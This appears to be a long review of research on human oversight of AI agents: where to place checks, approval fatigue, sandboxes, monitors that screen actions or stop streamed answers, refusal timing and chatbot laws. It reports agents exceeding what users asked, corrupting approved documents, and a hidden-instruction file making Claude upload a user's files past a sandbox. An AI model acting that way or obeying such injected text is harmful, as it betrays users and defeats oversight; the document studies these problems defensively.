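People miss more errors when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect but passed the automatic checks that participants could run. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the program 4 or 5 out of 5.

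Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average, and unsuccessful ones took 5.8. An effective check of complex work may therefore take minutes rather than the ten seconds in the simulation.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar problems with an agent that browses the web. Twelve employees of a technology company could edit its plan, take over its browser and read a log of its actions. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped another group find mistakes faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people who missed a mistake were more confident that the agent was right.

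A check that misses a mistake can be worse than no check. If the manager confirms step 12 without noticing a mistake in step 9, the model treats the first 12 steps as correct. When she later sees that the report is wrong, she will start looking for the mistake at step 13.

### Confirmed work that changes

Even if step 9 was right when the manager confirmed it, the agent may damage it later. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. The best of them, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. The errors were few but severe, and they accumulated. Newer models may do better, but an agent formatting the report at step 30 could still alter a table the manager approved at step 12.

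Software can guard against this by saving a copy of whatever she confirms and showing her any later changes. She then has to check only the changes, and if the report turns out to be wrong, she can safely start again from the saved copy, provided she checked it properly.

### Actions that need their own check

The model also assumes that the only harm from a mistake is lost time. If the last step of the task is to email the report to the board, the model treats a wrong email as a few seconds lost, the time the agent needs to send another. It also places each check after a step, but an email needs to be checked before it is sent.

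Including the harm from mistakes in the calculation would help. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the report is wrong, the person checking it would catch 40% of such mistakes, and a wrong report would take two hours to sort out. A check before sending then saves about 29 seconds on average (0.01 × 0.4 × 7,200 seconds), so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

This calculation is a poor guide for the worst actions, though. If the agent publishes customers' names, the customers are harmed while the manager saves time, and no number of quick reports compensates them. The 1% also comes from ordinary work, so it is least reliable in the unusual situations where an agent might delete the wrong archive. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. A required check guarantees the manager a chance to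 stop the action, but she may still miss the problem.

Designers then have to decide which actions count as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action:

- someone or something recorded the earlier state in full
- the person can restore it without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change

Deleting a public message fails the third condition, because people may already have read it. A saved copy may not be enough for a private file either, because in one set of experiments, restoring the earlier version erased whatever someone else had added since.

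Some actions can be partly repaired. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

People may disagree about how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original ones and 67 were more severe. The researchers then applied their rules to records of earlier agent runs. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, and a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes something would have required it 1,895 times, so the finer classes saved no interruptions. In 29 attacks that the researchers could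 trace to a particular action, their rules would have required approval every time, compared with 18 times for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

An agent can also limit interruptions by rearranging its work. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes postponing irreversible steps, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts and trial runs. The manager's agent could build the whole report, leave the email as a draft, and ask the manager once to check the report and approve sending it.

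### Where current products stop

Developers place most of their checks according to what an action could do. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. None of these documents describes the model's approach of spacing checks to save time.

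| Product | Before the work | During the work | Steps the agent leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | No plan approval described | Asks before actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, such as a booking or payment | Signing in |
| Auto browse in Chrome | The user reviews a plan | Asks before sending messages, submitting forms or changing data | Final payments, accepting terms, creating accounts |
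| Claude in Chrome | The user approves a plan, but only with manual approval in the older version of the side panel | In automatic mode, software reviews each action; Claude always asks before granting authorizations or entering sensitive information | Purchases, creating accounts, permanent deletions |
| Mistral's Work | No plan to approve | Asks before creating, changing, sending, posting or deleting anything in a connected service | None listed |

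According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user approved the website or the task earlier. Under this rule, the manager's general permission to work on the report would not cover sending customers' names to a new service.

Other checks have gaps, or users can turn them off. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting that lets ChatGPT take any supported action in some connected apps without further approval. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that Claude asks before permanently deleting files, but this protection doesn't apply when Claude controls the user's computer directly. Mistral lets users approve a type of action for a whole session, and warns that the stop button may not work once an action has reached an outside service.

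Approval can also involve more than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for confirmation or hand control back so that the person can change the details. The second option would suit a manager who wants to send the report, but to fewer people.

Coding agents have moved furthest from asking a person to approve each action. In its manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a separate program would instead review each action and block those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

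According to the same announcement, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of those single actions are routine, and people tend to approve repeated requests by reflex, so the gap does not prove that reviewing plans is a better way to catch mistakes. But reviewing a plan also lets the user correct mistakes before the agent has done work it would have to redo. For the sales report, the manager could review the plan while she is still at the chat window, then check the finished report before the agent emails it. If the agent's database queries often go wrong, a third check after it builds the first table would catch those mistakes before the agent repeats them in the other tables.

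## What happens when approval requests keep coming?

Suppose the finance manager's agent asks for permission each time it queries the company's database. She reads the first few requests closely, but by the thirtieth she clicks "Allow" almost as soon as the box appears. Repetition may have dulled her response (habituation), or she may be tired of making decisions (fatigue). She may also have learned that these queries are harmless and sensibly stopped reading the requests closely.

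Writers on AI agents often call all of this "approval fatigue", but the remedies differ. A redesigned request might counter habituation, a rest might counter fatigue, and no remedy is needed if her trust is justified.

### Three explanations for the same click

All three explanations predict that she will approve more requests over time, so her approval rate can't show which is right. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests are bad, and she rejects 90% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. She approves 82. If the agent improves and only 10 requests are bad, she approves 91. But she would also approve 91 if the agent stayed the same and she caught only 45% of the bad requests, and then 11 bad requests would get through instead of one.

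Other observations would separate the explanations better:

| What happens | Habituation | Fatigue | Justified trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request changes its appearance | She looks more closely again | Little change | Little change |
| She returns after a night's rest | She recovers partly | She recovers | Little change |
| A clearly dangerous request follows many harmless ones | She often misses it | She often misses it | She usually catches it |
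| The agent starts making more mistakes | Little change | Little change | She checks more once she notices |

### People who review agents' code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation among people who review pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). They analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. The 400 reviewers had each done at least ten of these reviews over about seven months.

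| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The 14.5-point rise in approval is the difference between the two extremes. Approval rose by less, 6.7 points, between the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

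Yu and colleagues see the 22% drop in comments as a sign that reviewers were putting in less effort. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But people usually comment on a line because something is wrong with it, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every word.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. People could still have been approving by reflex, because most of this time was probably waiting. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had a growing backlog. The data do not show how long anyone spent reading.

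The researchers checked several other explanations. The typical pull request did not get shorter, though changes of the same length can differ in difficulty. The researchers also estimated the separate effects of experience and calendar date for 343 reviewers. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%. These effects are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as the months pass, and a typical reviewer did only 17 reviews.

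Approval of agents' changes rose, while approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But improvements in the agents would explain this at least as well as habituation would, since the main agents in the study all received updates during the period. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts, which could mean that all three had improved.

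Better agents could therefore explain much of the rise. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not measure code quality. Researchers could settle the question by counting the faults that later turned up in approved code, or by planting faults and counting how many were approved.

### A planted danger

Anthropic tested Claude Code's permission requests with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

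Better agents cannot explain that fall. Justified trust is a poor explanation too, because someone who trusts an agent with routine commands should still stop an obviously destructive one. The fall could reflect habituation, fatigue or both. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been clicking faster from the start.

Repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have had a habit of approving requests. The testers also had little to lose in an environment that was not their own, so people working on their own files might do better.

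Older research on security warnings helps distinguish habituation from fatigue. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's eye movements and brain activity as they saw repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered at least partly between days. It declined much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing, which fatigue alone would not explain. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps, people also heeded warnings for longer when the design varied. Approval requests from agents already vary in wording, but the box and its buttons usually look the same.

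### Selective care

Developers describe approving requests partly out of habit and partly by judgment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

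But 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. People whose trust is justified should behave this way. These are self-reports, though, and the testers who missed dangerous commands might have given similar answers.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not be more careful than others when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. An action can do harm that never appears in the code,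 for example by sending a password to an outside service.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might need to do because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. This gives designers a reason to doubt that another security reminder would make users careful, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

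### Requests that explain too little

Some people may stop reading approval requests because reading them does not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review played a part in 105 cases. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information to judge it. Some cases involved both.

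For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell from the command what the program will do to her files. Even a careful reader may approve it. Listing the files that the program will alter might help, but changing the colour of the approval box would not.

These reports show how severe the harm from automatic approval can be. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their files, 40% involved a permanent loss. The reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people post about disasters more often than about sessions where nothing went wrong.

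### Experienced users approve more and step in more

People who approve fewer requests by hand may still pay just as much attention. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%.

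Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the agent and step in when it goes off track, instead of checking each action beforehand. If so, they are supervising differently but no less carefully. However, an agent that needs no approvals may do more in each turn, giving the user more chances to stop it, so some of the increase in interruptions may have nothing to do with attention. The people who keep using the product may also differ from those who leave.

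Watching the agent also works only if the user is paying attention. The finance manager has turned to her budget, and the agent may finish before she looks back.

### Approving a plan or setting rules

An agent can replace dozens of requests with one by asking the user to approve a plan before carrying it out. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but none of these studies measured how many dangerous actions get through when users approve plans instead. A plan can't list every command the agent will later choose, so the agent would have to ask again when it departs from the plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted it to stop when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of other developers.

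Users can also set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

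One group decided on every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Asked every time | Model screened first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
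| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules cut requests by about 40% but let through more unrequested actions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, someone approved 133 at the time and only 15 ran automatically, so badly written rules were not the main cause.

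Fatigue from too many requests cannot explain this result, since the group with rules saw fewer requests than the group that decided on everything. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test that. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake, either. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

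Developers tend to allow too much. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules, such as one allowing any Python program, were broad enough to permit almost anything.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can use. The agent can work inside it without asking for approval, because the software blocks everything outside it. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in its workspace, but denies it network access by default. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84%.

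Habituation can't weaken a sandbox, because a sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But sandboxes miss some problems, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for those. An agent can still delete the files in its own workspace. An outside researcher also reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account through a web address that the sandbox allowed.

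Sandboxes can also block legitimate work. Many products then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, which brings back the approval requests. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

Their alternative, YoloFS, lets an agent change files but holds the changes until the user reviews them at the end. It still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and needed less input from users. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit the task, so the user would have had to catch them in the final review.

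### Letting a model screen requests

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that in April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions as the agent worked. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model reviews actions instead, and the user hears about a blocked action only if Claude asks for permission or gets stuck. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

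In the test with 1,053 people, the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the model missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to just under 90%. The model's success rate stayed steady as sessions grew longer.

The model did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what employees wanted. In a separate test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but counted the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up code does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

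Anthropic ran or commissioned these tests of its own product, and the planted commands were clearer than many real dangers. The comparison is also with people who click through requests, and Anthropic says the automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

When a model screens approval requests, people see fewer of them, and a larger share should be refused. Yan's experiment showed no sign that this made people more careful. Seven of the ten requests that the model passed on to people were for actions nobody had asked for, compared with seven of 18 when people decided on everything. People still approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

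For the sales report, the agent could query the database through an account with read-only access to the sales tables, so it would not need approval for each query. It would still need the finance manager's approval to send the email, and the request should show her the recipients and attachments. If that is the only request she sees all morning, she will not have had time to get used to approving requests, but she may still approve it without looking.

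## When should a refusal come?

Suppose the finance manager wants to backdate an invoice to raise the quarter's total. The agent won't do it, but she could find this out at four points. It could tell her at the start of the session that it never changes dates in the accounts, or refuse when she first asks. It could spend half an hour helping her work out how far sales fall short and which later invoices would close the gap, then refuse when she asks it to change a date. Or it could start explaining how to make the change before a separate safety program cuts the answer off.

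| When she learns of the limit | What she has lost | Harm that may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before she starts | A few seconds reading a notice | None |
| At her first request | The time it took to write the request | None |
| After several helpful turns | The work that led up to the request, and perhaps her trust in the agent | Earlier answers may have given her most of what she needed |
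| Part-way through an answer | The rest of the answer, and perhaps any explanation | She has read whatever appeared before the cut |

By this reasoning, an earlier refusal is better on both counts. But hardly anyone seems to have tested this by varying when a refusal comes in a conversation while keeping its wording the same. Most research compares different wordings, or asks people to describe refusals they remember.

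### Stating a limit in advance

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who used AI for support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The paper divides the experience of a refusal into five stages: the expectations people bring, the moment the AI refuses, the wording, any referral to other help, and the aftermath.

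Expectations mattered because some users had come to see the AI as a friend. One got this idea from newspaper articles and acquaintances, and was angry when ChatGPT would not discuss something. Users wanted the AI to explain at the start what it could and couldn't do. One professional compared this with how she tells all her patients that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves. Patients who know this can decide what to reveal, but someone who is refused after confiding in an AI has had no such choice.

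But everyone has to read a notice, while only some people would ever run into the refusal. Suppose the notice takes five seconds to read and a late refusal wastes 20 minutes. The notice saves time overall if more than one user in 240 would otherwise run into the refusal. If only a quarter of users remember the notice, the threshold rises to one in 60.

Most items on a long list of forbidden tasks would fail this test. The agent could instead mention a limit when the conversation approaches it. If the manager asks which later invoices would close the gap, the agent can tell her that it won't change their dates. An agent that plans its work can also check the plan for steps it would refuse, before doing the work that leads up to them.

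### Refusing the first request

A refusal at the first request wastes little work, so the main risks are that it is mistaken or badly worded. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who had told an AI that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The AI replied that it couldn't give medical advice, but he would have preferred it to check whether it had understood him.

One professional gave the example of someone who asks where to find methamphetamine. A clinician would ask why, and might learn that the person's landlord had offered to accept the drug instead of rent. The AI should still not help find the drug, but it could help with the housing problem. Users recognised that asking why also gives someone with bad intentions a chance to invent an excuse.

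In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people each rated eight AI replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might want them for a coffee-table book or to turn them against a group of people. The study compared five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related help, partial help and full help. Partial help gave general information without usable details and never mentioned that the AI was holding anything back.

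People liked full help most, even when the researchers had asked them to imagine having a harmful motive. Partial help came second. Compared with full help, it lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Ratings also depended heavily on how well the reply matched people's expectations. This fits the case for stating limits early, although people judged the match only after reading the reply.

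Partial help may look better in a single exchange than it would over months of use. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees called indirect refusals "camouflage". Blunt refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer them because she could at least tell what was happening. If the manager got a pleasant explanation of how companies date invoices, she might keep waiting for a change the agent would never make. The agent would be clearer if it told her that it won't change the date, then offered to help explain the shortfall to the board. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment rated this kind of reply above a flat refusal but below partial help.

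Current models often make the user feel at fault. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that most refusals were explicit and gave ethical reasons. Tang and colleagues' interviewees preferred wording that attributed the refusal to the system's limits, such as one app's message that it was still learning to talk about a topic. Such wording may be kinder to someone in distress, but it would mislead the manager, because the agent is refusing to falsify a record and would still refuse after more learning.

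### Rare and frequent refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people mind refusals more when refusals are frequent. They showed 599 people in the United States an AI's answers, some correct and some false, to 18 general-knowledge questions. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In one group of each pair, the AI explained its refusals by saying it had found too little or conflicting information.

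| Average satisfaction with refusals, from 1 to 5 | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations clearly helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Explanations may have helped less because people lose patience with frequent refusals. They may also have become repetitive, since people who saw four refusals read each of the two explanations twice.

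After the session, people who had received explanations had a less negative view of AI refusals in general. How often the AI refused made no reliable difference on average, but people with a high need for closure, measured with six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain," viewed frequent refusals more negatively. They also gave a better overall rating to the AI that never refused, although overall ratings of the five versions did not differ reliably across all participants.

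People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A company that adjusted its AI to maximise satisfaction could therefore end up with one that guesses when it should refuse.

The AI in this experiment refused because it lacked knowledge, so people might react differently when an AI refuses because a request is dangerous. The experiment also measured only opinions. Participants could not rephrase a question, argue or switch to another AI, so the results don't show what people do after a refusal.

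Nahar and colleagues write that they could not examine how a refusal affected ratings of later answers, because the questions came in random order. If the software recorded that order, the randomization could help with that analysis, since the same refusal would have come early for some people and late for others. But the questions were unrelated, so a refusal at question 17 did not waste work on the first 16.

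### Refusing after many helpful turns

In a long conversation, a refusal can also damage the user's relationship with the AI. One user told Tang and colleagues that when ChatGPT stopped engaging, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another felt betrayed when it wouldn't take his side in an online quarrel. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

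Some people later accepted the refusal. The user who had felt he was losing a friend decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, though he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre. Another user turned to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused. In the survey, users and professionals rated the effects of refusals at 3.49 out of 7 in the short term and 4.07 in the long term, where higher scores meant more helpful. They were mostly judging written scenarios, so these figures don't show that anyone's wellbeing recovered.

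Tang and colleagues argue that a refusal is worse coming from an AI that has encouraged intimacy and hidden its limits than the same refusal from one that was open from the start. That is plausible, but interviews with six users can't show how much worse it is. The accounts also don't separate the timing of a refusal from its wording or from how attached the person had become.

People often object to a refusal, and the AI then has to respond again. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "refusal looping", in which a chatbot keeps repeating the same refusal. In its example, a user argues that theft is excusable because the shop has insurance, and the chatbot twice replies with the same sentence about not encouraging illegal behavior.

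The researchers write that users faced with repeated refusals escalate or stop interacting, but they simulated those users with a language model. They instructed the model to become angrier through the middle of each conversation and to disengage towards the end, so its responses can't show how real people react.

The simulation tests how chatbots cope with pressure. GPT-4o made at least one mistake, such as showing shallow sympathy or giving inconsistent advice, in 64% of conversations without scripted escalation and 77% with it. Deng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should respond to the user's argument and offer a way forward instead of repeating itself. If the manager replies that the customer agreed to buy before the quarter ended, the agent could ask for the contract and check which quarter the sale belongs in.

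The evidence doesn't show whether the style or the timing of a refusal matters more. Studies have measured how style affects people's ratings of a single reply, whereas the case for early refusals rests on interviews and reasoning about wasted effort. Researchers could compare the two by giving people a task that an agent won't complete. The agent would refuse some people at the start and others after 20 minutes, using the same two wordings in both groups. The researchers could then record who gives up, who rephrases the request and who takes it to another AI.

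Sometimes an agent can't refuse early because only a late request reveals what the earlier ones were for, or because risk builds up over a long conversation. The agent should still refuse then. The half hour the manager has spent is a reason to offer her another use for the work, but it doesn't justify falsifying the invoice.

### Stopping an answer part-way

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A safety program that waits for the full answer either delays every answer or lets people read harmful text before removing it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks each token as it appears and stops the answer after counting a set number of harmful ones.

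The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. It caught about half within the first 10% of the answer and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in the researchers' collection averaged about 416 words, so a user might typically read around 75 words before the answer stopped.

The monitor also receives the user's request, which may help explain how it detects harm so early. About 99% of the harmful answers were responses to harmful requests. But blocking every harmful request would have been too strict, because about a third of the answers to such requests were harmless. The monitor has better evidence of whether an answer is harmful once the answer has begun, but the user may then see some of the harmful text.

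A monitor that waits for more harmful tokens before stopping an answer raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful answers. As Li and colleagues increased the required number of tokens, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers that the monitor stopped fell from about 99% to 91%.

With the best setting, the largest version stopped 97.2% of harmful answers and 2.3% of harmless ones. But 44% of the answers in the collection were harmful, far more than in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the monitor would stop about 97 of them and 226 harmless ones, so about 70% of its interruptions would be mistakes. The real share could be lower, because many of the harmless answers in the collection responded to harmful requests and were probably harder to judge than everyday ones.

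Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor to predict where an answer is heading. For each unfinished answer in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and a safety model scored every completed answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The monitor learned to predict the average:

risk = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

Suppose an answer so far reads "To hide the loss from the auditors, first". If 12 continuations score 1 and 4 score 0, the risk is 0.75, even though the answer hasn't yet given any harmful advice.

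The largest version stepped in on time for 92.6% of 813 harmful answers, late for 2.5% and never for 4.9%. It also wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless answers chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones. Training it on the worst continuation instead of the average raised the on-time rate to 95.1% and the false-alarm rate to 6.8%.

Neither team tested how people react when an answer stops, and much may depend on what appears in its place. According to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, when a safety classifier stops one of Claude's answers, the developer's software receives the text so far and a code marking a refusal, but no message for the user, so the developer has to write one. Anthropic also advises developers to reset the conversation automatically. If a developer did that without explaining it, the manager would see half a sentence, then an agent with no record of their earlier work together.

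Delaying the display slightly could avoid many of these cuts. Microsoft (2023) warned that when its filters ran alongside the text, users might see some harmful content before the filters flagged it, and it limited this option to approved customers. Kavumba and colleagues' monitor takes less than a hundredth of a second per decision, but they count it as on time if it acts by the end of the sentence where the harm begins, so someone reading along could still see most of that sentence.

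If the software displayed each sentence only once it was complete, an on-time stop would come before the user saw any of the harmful sentence. In 91% of the test answers, the harmful sentence was the first one, so the user would see no partial answer and the software could show an ordinary refusal with a reason.

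## Should long conversations be interrupted by the clock or by signs of risk?

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request, but a conversation can become harmful over hours or weeks without including any request the chatbot should refuse. Suppose the finance manager's 16-year-old son talks to a companion chatbot, one that acts as a friend, from eight in the evening until midnight. He may be writing a fantasy story with it, or he may have told it twenty minutes in that he wants to die.

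Software could step in after a set time or when it detects signs of danger in what he writes. A timed reminder might suggest taking a break or say that the chatbot is not human. A three-hour timer would interrupt the story at eleven and do nothing for the first three hours of the other conversation. A risk detector could respond in that conversation at twenty past eight, but it might miss what he meant, or mistake a character's death in the story for his own plans.

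### Laws with a three-hour clock

California and New York both require timed notices. California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) applies when a companion chatbot's operator knows that a user is a minor. At least every three hours, the operator must remind the user to take a break and say that the chatbot is not human. New York's rule (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025) covers users of any age but does not require a suggestion to take a break.

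California will soon replace its rule with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 and which sets time limits for children. The table uses the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and, for New York's crisis rule, Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

| | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 | New York |
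|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Now | From July 1, 2027 | Since November 5, 2025 |
| Who gets the timed rule | Known minors | Under-18s | Everyone |
| Timed rule | Break reminder and "not human" notice at least every three hours | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes the limits; periodic AI notices | "Not human" notice at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |
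| Signs of suicide or self-harm | Refer any user to crisis services | For a credible and imminent threat to a child, also alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline | Refer any user to crisis services |

SB 1119 deletes the three-hour rule, but its own time limits do not start until July 2027. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on January 1, 2027. If the deletion also takes effect then, California will have no timed rule for the first half of 2027.

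When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the California law lets the operator either alert parents or offer a helpline connection. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the alert as mandatory. Once the operator knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent if practicable.

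The new limits may also affect adults, because an operator that does not determine its users' ages has to apply the children's settings to everyone. California's lawmakers had earlier considered requiring a notice every three hours for users of all ages, in the version of SB 243 that the state's Senate Judiciary Committee analysed. The finance manager's agent is exempt because California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for business operations or productivity.

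### What a reminder is supposed to do

In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York lawmaker Alex Bores argued for notices reminding people that they are talking to an AI. He said people know this at first but start to react as if the AI were a person, and a reminder interrupts that growing attachment. Break reminders have the simpler aim of getting people to notice the time. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions.

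Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed the case for notices in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, part of which rests on research:

- People in relationships with chatbots generally know that the chatbot is not human, and become attached anyway.
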